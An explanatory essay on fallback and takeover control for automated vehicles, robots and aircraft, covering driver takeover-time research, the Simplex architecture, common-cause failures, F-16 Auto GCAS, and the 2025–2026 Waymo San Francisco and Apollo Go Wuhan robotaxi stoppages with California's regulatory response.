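A hospital that owes its patients a fallback still has to choose one that works. Suppose the delivery robot's computer crashes while the robot is rolling toward a patient. To protect him, a fallback has to meet four requirements:

- Detection: something has to register that the computer has crashed.
- Timing: the fallback has to take control while it can still prevent the harm.
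- Safe state: it has to bring the robot to a condition in which it can remain without endangering anyone.
- Independence: the fault that crashed the computer must not disable the fallback as well.

The technician with the joystick could fail on all four counts. His screen might freeze on the last picture, so that nothing looks wrong. He might need five seconds when he has two. He might steer around the patient but leave the robot blocking a fire door. And if his commands go through the crashed computer, the joystick won't work. A cruder option is a spring-loaded brake that clamps the wheels whenever the computer stops sending a regular signal. It does better on every count except where the robot ends up.

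### A human takes over

The most familiar fallback for an automated car is its driver. SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere and in all conditions). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film. When the car reaches its limits, it makes a takeover request, for example with a sound and a message, and the driver has to take control. A Level 4 car must be able to reach safety even if nobody responds.

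*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study give the best idea of what affects take-over time.

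| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five or fewer studies each.

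The figure of 2.72 seconds depends partly on the deadlines the experimenters chose, because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. Designers therefore cannot rely on it as a fixed human reaction time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, which left them less than 2 seconds to avoid the hazard. Drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04 on average, which left them almost 4.

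Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Suppose individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would then need more than 7 seconds, and one in 1,000 would need about 10. Real drivers may be slower still. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in an experiment probably expect something to happen, whereas a Level 3 driver might get her first takeover request after months of reading without interruption, and may be out of practice at driving.

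Martens and Zhang note that the analysis did not cover the quality of takeovers, and a driver who touches the brake may still drive badly. One review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better, and judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Another considered 10 seconds adequate. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2018) used 753 simulated takeovers to model the probability of a crash and the driver's speed of response. The time available, traffic density and earlier practice strongly influenced performance, while the driver's age and what she had been doing explained little. In every experiment, the hazard was two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the result may not hold for other hazards.

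The research is less clear about traffic. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that heavier traffic shortened takeover times, while Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened them by about half a second. Both reviews found that requests shorten takeover times, but the 51-study review puts the reduction at 65 percent, far more than the reduction of about half a second in the table.

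The UN's rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, give a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. That seems long enough for most drivers, but the car has to keep driving safely in the meantime. A takeover request therefore suits limits the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway. It is a poor fallback when the computer suddenly fails, because the same computer would have to drive for those 10 seconds.

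### The machine stops itself

If the driver doesn't respond, or there is no driver, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. The risk may be minimal only compared with driving on, and it depends heavily on where the car stops.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes | Traffic behind may hit it |
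| On the shoulder | Brakes, steering, and sensors to the side and rear | Fast traffic passes close to the car and anyone who gets out |
| In a car park near the next exit | Almost everything, for several more minutes | Little, once the car arrives |

The safest place to stop is also the hardest for a faulty car to reach. A car with a faulty camera might still be able to pull onto the shoulder, but one that has lost its steering has to stop in its lane, even on a busy motorway.

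Some machines can't stop without causing harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, says that no response is safe for every robot, because an immediate stop can be dangerous if the robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone. A two-legged robot falls over if it cuts power to its joints. A robot that freezes while lifting an old man out of bed leaves him hanging in the air.

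An ordinary aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, suggests circling at a safe distance from obstacles instead of stopping. A spacecraft can similarly move to an orbit that won't bring it near anything. But the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, so circling only gives someone time to arrange a landing.

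Medical devices also differ in whether they should stop after a fault. A pump that delivers morphine should usually stop, since too much can stop a patient's breathing, while too little leaves the patient in pain. A ventilator should keep delivering breaths in a simpler mode if it can, and sound an alarm, because a patient who can't breathe without it may suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops. Hospitals also keep a bag by the bed that a nurse can squeeze to push air into the lungs. The bag needs no electricity or software, so it is independent of the ventilator, but it works only if a nurse hears the alarm and reaches the bed in time.

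### A simpler controller takes over

A machine that can't safely stop may be able to switch to a simpler controller, as the ventilator does. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a general design for this, the Simplex architecture. It has a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them.

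Sha illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they can prove correct and a fast one that they can't. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct however bad the fast program is.

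A car's steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's decision module therefore checks something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe after the command. If so, it lets the complex controller carry on, and otherwise it rejects the command.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, can always keep the machine safe. A machine can leave the recoverable states long before anything visibly goes wrong. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

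For a car whose simple controller just brakes in a straight line, the decision module can calculate the boundary. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration, the distance the car needs is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is how far the car travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking. At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, braking takes 40 metres. An automatic switch with a half-second delay adds 10 metres, for a total of 50. A person who needs 5 seconds to start braking adds 100 metres, for a total of 140.

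| Delay before braking | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (automatic switch) | 15 m | 50 m | 105 m |
| 2.7 s (average driver) | 37 m | 94 m | 171 m |
| 5 s (slow driver) | 60 m | 140 m | 240 m |
| 10 s (very slow driver) | 110 m | 240 m | 390 m |

Suppose the decision module checks ten times a second, and the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second. The simple controller needs 50 metres to stop the car, which rolls for 10 metres and then brakes for 40. At 52 metres from the lorry, the module leaves the complex controller in charge, because the car will still be 50 metres away at the next check. At 50 metres, the next check would come too late, so the module switches to the simple controller immediately. The car would then stop just as it touched the lorry, so engineers would add a safety margin.

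With the slow driver as the fallback, the car would have to detect the lorry 140 metres, or 7 seconds, ahead. The driver and the car can also share the braking. If the car brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared until she takes over, it will have slowed to 10 metres a second by then, and the total distance falls from 140 metres to 85.

The switching rule is only as good as its assumptions about the simple controller. On a wet road that allowed a deceleration of only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car would need 90 metres to stop. If the rule still switched at 50 metres, the car would hit the lorry at about 14 metres per second. But a rule that always allowed for ice, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, would start braking 210 metres away even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026)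 says that Simplex designs in general depend on how well engineers can describe the states from which the simple controller can recover.

The decision module also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the car had slowed enough, the complex controller might speed up again and force another switch, making the car lurch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes waiting until the simple controller has had time to stabilise the machine.

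Airliners use versions of this idea. Sha describes the Boeing 777's normal flight controller as a sophisticated new design and its secondary controller as based on the 747's, which engineers had understood for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could still fly it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, Airbus computers step down from normal law to alternate law and then to direct law, and there is also a mechanical backup.

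A simpler controller may also do less for the pilot. Sha's design requires the simple controller to keep the machine safe by itself, while alternate law on Air France 447 relied on the pilots to avoid a stall.

### Faults that disable the backup

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. If the simple controller or the decision module fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Running all three on one computer is risky because an operating system crash could disable them together. Sha and his collaborators worked on putting the simple controller on a separate chip that doesn't need the operating system.

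A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both a system and its backup. Suppose the primary and backup controllers each fail once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the machine needs them. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of the primary's failures also disable the backup. This figure is only an assumption, but it changes the result dramatically. If *p* is the primary's failure rate, *q* the backup's, and *β* the share of primary failures that also disable the backup, then

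$$P_{\text{both fail}} = p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,q]$$

| Share of primary failures that disable the backup (*β*) | Backup's own failure rate (*q*) | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 demands |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 demands |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 demands |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 91,000 demands |

If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, the two controllers fail together about 50 times as often as independent ones would. Making the backup ten times more reliable barely helps, because most double failures come from shared causes. Reducing shared-cause failures from 5 percent to 1 percent helps far more.

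The first Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its motion, both running the same software from the slower Ariane 4. In June 1996, about 37 seconds into the flight, a number grew too large for the software to convert. The backup unit shut down, followed a fraction of a second later by the primary. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The backup could have taken over if the primary unit had broken, but it could not protect against an error in the software they shared.

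*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that supposedly redundant parts may share dependencies such as software, communication, calibration and power. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* discusses avoiding software faults through rigorous development and tolerating them by making the two redundant channels different, for example in the data they use. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that writing the software differently does not guarantee independent failures. A fallback that works on a different principle, such as a spring-loaded brake, is more likely to be independent.

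### When a machine backs up a pilot

A machine can also be the fallback for a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

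Auto GCAS works like a Simplex architecture in which the pilot is the complex controller. Its software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

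The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. A needless pull-up can be dangerous, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't act if the aircraft is landing, refuelling in the air, or flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre, or if a part the system relies on has failed.

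Researchers in 1995 studied how late an automatic recovery should begin by having pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that the recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up by then.

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one himself, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or switch the system off. A disoriented pilot is a harder case than an unconscious one, who has made no decision for the system to overrule. A disoriented pilot may believe he is flying level when he is diving, and interrupting the recovery could kill him. Letting the pilot override the system still seems justified because the map or a sensor could be wrong, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots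 to trust the system.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system. Neither page dates its count, so one count may just be older. The potential benefit is large, since Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

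Some of the pilots might have survived without Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, then woke when another pilot called him and regained control of the aircraft himself. Taiwan had not yet installed the system, partly because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

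A month after the Taiwanese pilot's escape, another of the country's F-16s crashed into the sea. In the NOWnews report, a former instructor cautions against blaming the crash on the lack of the system, because the system needs data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. The designers' rule that the system must do no harm has the same drawback. Switching the system off when its data are unreliable prevents it from flying a working aircraft into the ground, but leaves the pilot unprotected when something else has already gone wrong.

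### What a handover must communicate

When a machine hands control to a person, she needs to know that she now has it, how long she has to act, where the danger is, what has failed, and what still works. The technician's screen at the blocked doorway showed only a stop code. A better message would be "You have control. Front sensor failed. Brakes and steering work. Patient on the floor 2 metres ahead."

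A driver with 7 seconds to take control has no time to read. The car should first alert her with a sound or vibration, then give the one instruction she needs, such as "brake". The explanation can come once the car is stable, unless she needs to know the cause to choose the right action, as the pilots of Air France 447 did.

The machine should also confirm that the person has taken control before giving it up. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of this, and steady steering with eyes on the road is better. If the person doesn't respond, the machine should use its remaining ability to stop or switch to a simpler controller. The return of control to the machine should be just as clear. Auto GCAS, for example, signals to the pilot when a recovery starts and when it ends.

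### Testing a fallback

Testing should cover the whole sequence from the fault to the safe state, because each part can work by itself while the sequence fails. A hospital that tests only a robot's brake won't find out that the robot's computer, after crashing, keeps sending the signal that holds the brake open.

The US Air Force tested Auto GCAS on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, which runs its fighter units. Even if the tests were independent and realistic, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million. Nobody can demonstrate the reliability of a whole machine and its backup this way, so engineers also have to look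 directly for causes that could make both fail. They can cut the power, disconnect the network or feed both controllers the same false reading, and check whether the backup still works.

A fallback also needs tests in which it should do nothing, because Auto GCAS would have been useless if false alarms had led pilots to turn it off. If the fallback is a person, some tests should come without warning while she is doing whatever the rules allow. A driver who knows that a request to take over is coming in the next ten minutes will probably respond faster than one who is absorbed in a film.

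A backup needs repeated testing because it can fail unnoticed while the primary system works. Suppose the robot's emergency brake seizes about once in 1,000 days, and nobody notices because the robot normally slows down with its motors. If the hospital tests the brake once a year, the brake will be out of action about 16 percent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to 1.5 percent, and tests every two days would reduce it to 0.1 percent. The robot could test the brake itself by clamping it and trying to move whenever it returns to its charger.

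## Fallback control for whole fleets

The hospital's technician can free a stuck delivery robot in about a minute, so he is a good fallback as long as the other twenty-nine robots are running. If a fire alarm closes every door in the building, all thirty will stop and need his help at once, and the last one will wait about half an hour.

One person can back up many machines only because they usually get into trouble at different times. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis, and each asks a remote operator for help once every two hours on average, independently of the others. The operators will get about 500 requests in an average hour, and between about 455 and 545 in 95% of hours. A company that can answer 720 an hour will hardly ever fall behind. But the requests aren't always independent, since a power cut can make hundreds of cars ask at the same moment. One event then defeats the backup,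 as in a common-cause failure, but here the backup may be working properly and just be too small.

### Remote assistance, remote driving and technicians

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the car or confirms its plan, but the car still controls its own movement. For example, a car that can't determine whether cones close its lane might send a picture for the person to check. In remote driving, the person elsewhere steers and brakes. A field technician goes to the car and drives, pushes or tows it away.

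The times in this table are assumptions, but they give a rough idea of how many cars each kind of help can reach.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Technician on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must still work | The car's driving software and the data link | The link, the cameras, the brakes and the steering | The road to the car |
| Time for each car | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
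| Cars that 12 people can help in an hour | 720 | 180 | 24 |

Remote assistance reaches the most cars but depends most on their software, which must be able to drive and accept the advice. Remote driving can rescue a car whose software cannot handle the situation, but it requires a fast link, because a car moving at 10 metres a second travels 5 metres during a half-second delay. Technicians need no link, but the traffic jam caused by the stopped cars may delay them.

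### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections, and sometimes in the middle of them, with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune that five of the cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

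Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting in streets that were already full. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. When officials urged people to stay off the roads, the company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

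On 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In one case, city staff who contacted Waymo waited almost an hour for a response.

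The figure of 1,500 is probably a count of stalls rather than cars, because Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's fleet in the city at only 800 to 1,000. If so, the cars stalled roughly once for every five dark signals they crossed, although some may have been stuck in traffic rather than waiting for an answer. Waymo's figure and the city's are therefore compatible, since a fleet can get through most intersections and still block many.

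City officials also objected to how much work the cars created for police and firefighters. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". The blackout is weak evidence for this, since first responders directly handled only two of the 63 retrievals that the city could confirm. But Carroll was complaining about a longer pattern, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on first responders. In August 2025, for example, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City. Senator Dave Cortese's office reported in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

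### Three diagnoses

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed. He called the jams an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

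Mary Cummings, who proposed certifying weapons in advance, thinks the remote staff were the weak point. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she says remote operations exist for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should. She wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman would both require companies to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

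The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations, most of them before Waymo had given its own:

- The blackout might have cut the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to receive any help.
- The remote staff might have been able to reach the cars, but the cars' software might have rejected everything they suggested.
- The company might have been bad at sorting and assigning more requests than its staff could answer.
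- Some cars were blocking others, so staff had to free them in the right order.

In its statement, Waymo described a backlog and mentioned neither a lost connection nor rejected advice, which fits the third explanation and Koopman's diagnosis. Smith's first explanation still matters for the next emergency, because an earthquake could easily bring down the mobile network and the traffic lights together.

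Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this should count as Level 4, since it hasn't reached safety by itself. If it pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. He would like the engineering standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify. The distinction matters more for a fleet than for a single car, because 300 cars stopped in traffic lanes can close a district.

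### A queue of robotaxis

Waymo refused to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, so nobody outside the company can reconstruct the backlog. An imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars can show how a backlog develops. This fleet has 12 operators, and each request takes one minute, so together they can answer 720 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the cars make 500 requests an hour, and a car waits only a few seconds on average for an operator.

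Then the lights go out, and every moving car asks for help five times an hour. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 5,000 requests an hour, about seven times what the operators can answer. The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. As more cars stop, fewer requests come in, until the moving cars ask exactly as often as the operators can answer. If *N* is the number of cars, *C* the number of requests that the operators can answer in an hour, and *r* the number that each moving car makes in an hour, the fleet settles at

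$$\text{cars moving} = \frac{C}{r}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{N}{C} - \frac{1}{r}$$

Here, 144 cars (720 ÷ 5) are moving and the other 856 are waiting. The average wait is 856 ÷ 720 hours, or about 71 minutes. A typical car repeatedly drives for 12 minutes and then waits about 71 minutes for an answer.

Nearly 300 cars are waiting after five minutes, and half the fleet after about eleven. Koopman's advice to suspend the service early is sound, but the company would have only a few minutes to follow it. If the lights come back on once the fleet has settled, and the cars return to requesting help once every two hours, the operators still need about two hours to clear the backlog.

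The company could hire more operators, write software that sends fewer requests for help, or program the cars to take a default action when nobody answers within two minutes.

| Change | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 144 | 856 | 71 minutes |
| 24 operators | 288 | 712 | 30 minutes |
| 84 operators | 923 | 77 | 1 minute |
| Two requests an hour | 360 | 640 | 53 minutes |
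| One request an hour | 720 | 280 | 23 minutes |
| Default: go ahead carefully | 857 | 143 | 2 minutes |
| Default: park | 144 | Up to 24, with about 830 parked | Up to 2 minutes |

Doubling the staff would still leave most of the fleet stopped in the road. Keeping up would take 84 operators, 72 of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about power outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is cheap and would probably work in another blackout, but it would not help with a problem the engineers haven't anticipated.

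Letting the cars go ahead by default gets traffic moving without new staff, but operators then answer only about one request in six, and the software handles the rest without the human check it had requested. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that wrongly went ahead there could hit somebody. Misreading hand-directed traffic also led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.

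Parking is the safer default. It ends most of the rides but clears the lanes for ambulances. However, the cars would have to find about 830 legal spaces in a crowded city without help. A car that can't find one might at least move out of the intersection.

The order in which operators answer cars matters too, as Smith suspected. Suppose one answer in five goes to a car that can't use it because another robotaxi is in its way, so it has to request help again later. The operators then release only 576 cars an hour, the number of cars moving falls to 115, and the average wait rises to 92 minutes. A company could recover this loss with better software for its operators, without hiring anyone.

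### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began getting reports that driverless taxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some were in the fast lane or on elevated roads, and other drivers rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries.

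Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute trip took almost two hours. He could have opened the door, but traffic was passing too close for him to get out. Nobody answered when he called customer service. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause.

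Passengers had different experiences with the emergency buttons in the cars. TechNode (2026) reports that the buttons failed. But Lu's car left the main carriageway after the emergency system responded. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), reached an agent within seconds and got out. The buttons may have worked until too many people pressed them.

Police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that when so many cars stop together, a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central computers is a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message is consistent with this. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop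 where they were. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings, but in September FintecDaily noted that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause. A lost connection is the best explanation so far, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it.

If it is right, Wuhan needed a different remedy from San Francisco. Waymo's cars could apparently connect to the operators but had to wait for them. A car with no connection can't get help from any operator, so 84 operators would have been no more use in Wuhan than 12. Only a default action that runs on the car's own computer, or technicians who go to the car, would help in both cities. Zhu thinks the cars should have been able to pull over. Stopping suddenly was also a more dangerous default in Wuhan than in San Francisco, because many of the cars were on fast roads instead of at intersections.

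China's draft national safety standard likewise requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems, not leave it to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to ifeng. The government's more immediate response was to suspend new permits for driverless cars nationwide, which Gioino says stopped companies from enlarging their fleets or expanding to more cities. The suspension keeps the problem from growing but doesn't fix it in cars already on the road. In Wuhan, Apollo Go stopped taking passengers for four months. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in late November it was still running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

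### California's rules for stalled fleets

Four months after the blackout, California's DMV approved its emergency exclusion zones and its 30-second rule for calls from emergency officials. Asperin (2026) reports in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* that a separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777, also lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

The citations assign blame but don't move any cars. A company could comply with the 30-second rule without adding capacity, by moving staff from the cars to the telephones. If the imaginary company moved three of its 12 operators, firefighters would get an answer at once, but the average car would wait 99 minutes instead of 71. The rule is still worthwhile because the officer on the telephone may know which car is blocking an ambulance, and the operator can free that one first.

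Emergency zones reduce the need for help by keeping cars away from the places where they would do the most harm. They work on cars that can still move and have a connection. A zone drawn around the substation before the cars arrived might have kept that road open, but it would have done little for a car already stuck there and nothing for a car in Wuhan that had lost contact.

Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028, goes further. Companies already had to provide an emergency telephone line and a device in each car that let officials talk to a remote operator. But Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, points out that nothing required companies to send anyone when a car crashed or blocked the road. The official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026)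 lists the bill's main duties.

| What companies must do | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Send a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials | Capacity, at one car per technician |
| Have enough communications capacity for the greatest number of remote sessions at one time | Capacity in the link, though not necessarily more staff |
| Give remote staff the means to put a vehicle without manual controls in neutral, move it as an official directs, or turn it off | A way to clear single cars, if the link works |
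| Tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure | Information that lets ambulances take another road |
| Employ remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a licence valid in California | Qualifications, but no capacity |
| Report response times to the DMV every quarter | Evidence of whether a company has enough staff |
| Pay civil penalties for certain violations | Blame, and some incentive to prepare |

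The duty to send technicians is the most valuable of these, because it works when the software, the link or the operators have failed, and it moves the work from firefighters back to the company. But while it is practical for dozens of cars, it is too slow for hundreds. If each car took half an hour, twelve technicians would need more than two and a half hours for the 63 retrievals in the San Francisco blackout, and about 36 hours for the 856 waiting cars in the example. The DMV has until July 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly technicians must arrive.

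The duty to have enough communications capacity may be weak. A company with 12 operators never has more than 12 remote sessions at once, so a link that can carry 12 might satisfy the rule while 856 cars wait, depending on how the DMV interprets the greatest number of sessions. A minimum number of staff would close this loophole. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) lists a requirement of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, but the official summary does not include this ratio, so it probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. Under that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 would have needed 334 people, four times as many as the imaginary company needs in a blackout.

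The ability to put a vehicle in neutral could even prolong the practice Carroll complained about, because someone then has to push the vehicle, and the firefighter who requested the shift to neutral will often have to do it.

IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. Fines that small don't justify the expense of reserve staff for a fleet. At $30 an hour each, keeping 72 extra operators on duty around the clock would cost about $19 million a year, as much as 1,900 of the largest fines. By comparison, the city counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services on the night of the blackout. A company might still invest in reserves to protect its permit, since losing access to a city or to the freeways, as Waymo did in November 2026, costs far more than a fine.

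The federal government has so far done less. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, warned in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" in robotaxis' encounters with emergency crews. The warning carries no fines and provides no operators or technicians, but it makes it harder for a company to claim after the next stoppage that nobody could have foreseen it. That claim was already weak in San Francisco, where Fortune found that transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of standstills before the state approved the commercial service in 2023.

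### The operators' case

Waymo describes the blackout as an extraordinary event, with congestion so bad that the city asked people to stay at home. Human drivers were stuck too. On this view, the company should not have to employ dozens of people to wait all year for such a night when a software update can remove most of the requests. Waymo also says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Its low crash rate gives the argument some force, because rules that made robotaxis much more expensive could keep people in cars that crash more often.

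The most detailed objection to the California law comes from a libertarian think tank rather than an operator. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), which responded to an April version of the bill, argues that the bill imposes rigid, prescriptive rules instead of performance standards. This is a fair criticism of the rule about where remote drivers sit. A company that could call on trained drivers in another country during an emergency might clear the roads sooner, although American police would find it harder to question them after a crash.

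The objection is less convincing as a reason to leave the matter to the companies. A software update for blackouts prepares the cars for a repeat of the last emergency, but Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could damage the roads and the mobile network as well as the lights. Waymo also declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, so the city can't check whether the company is ready.

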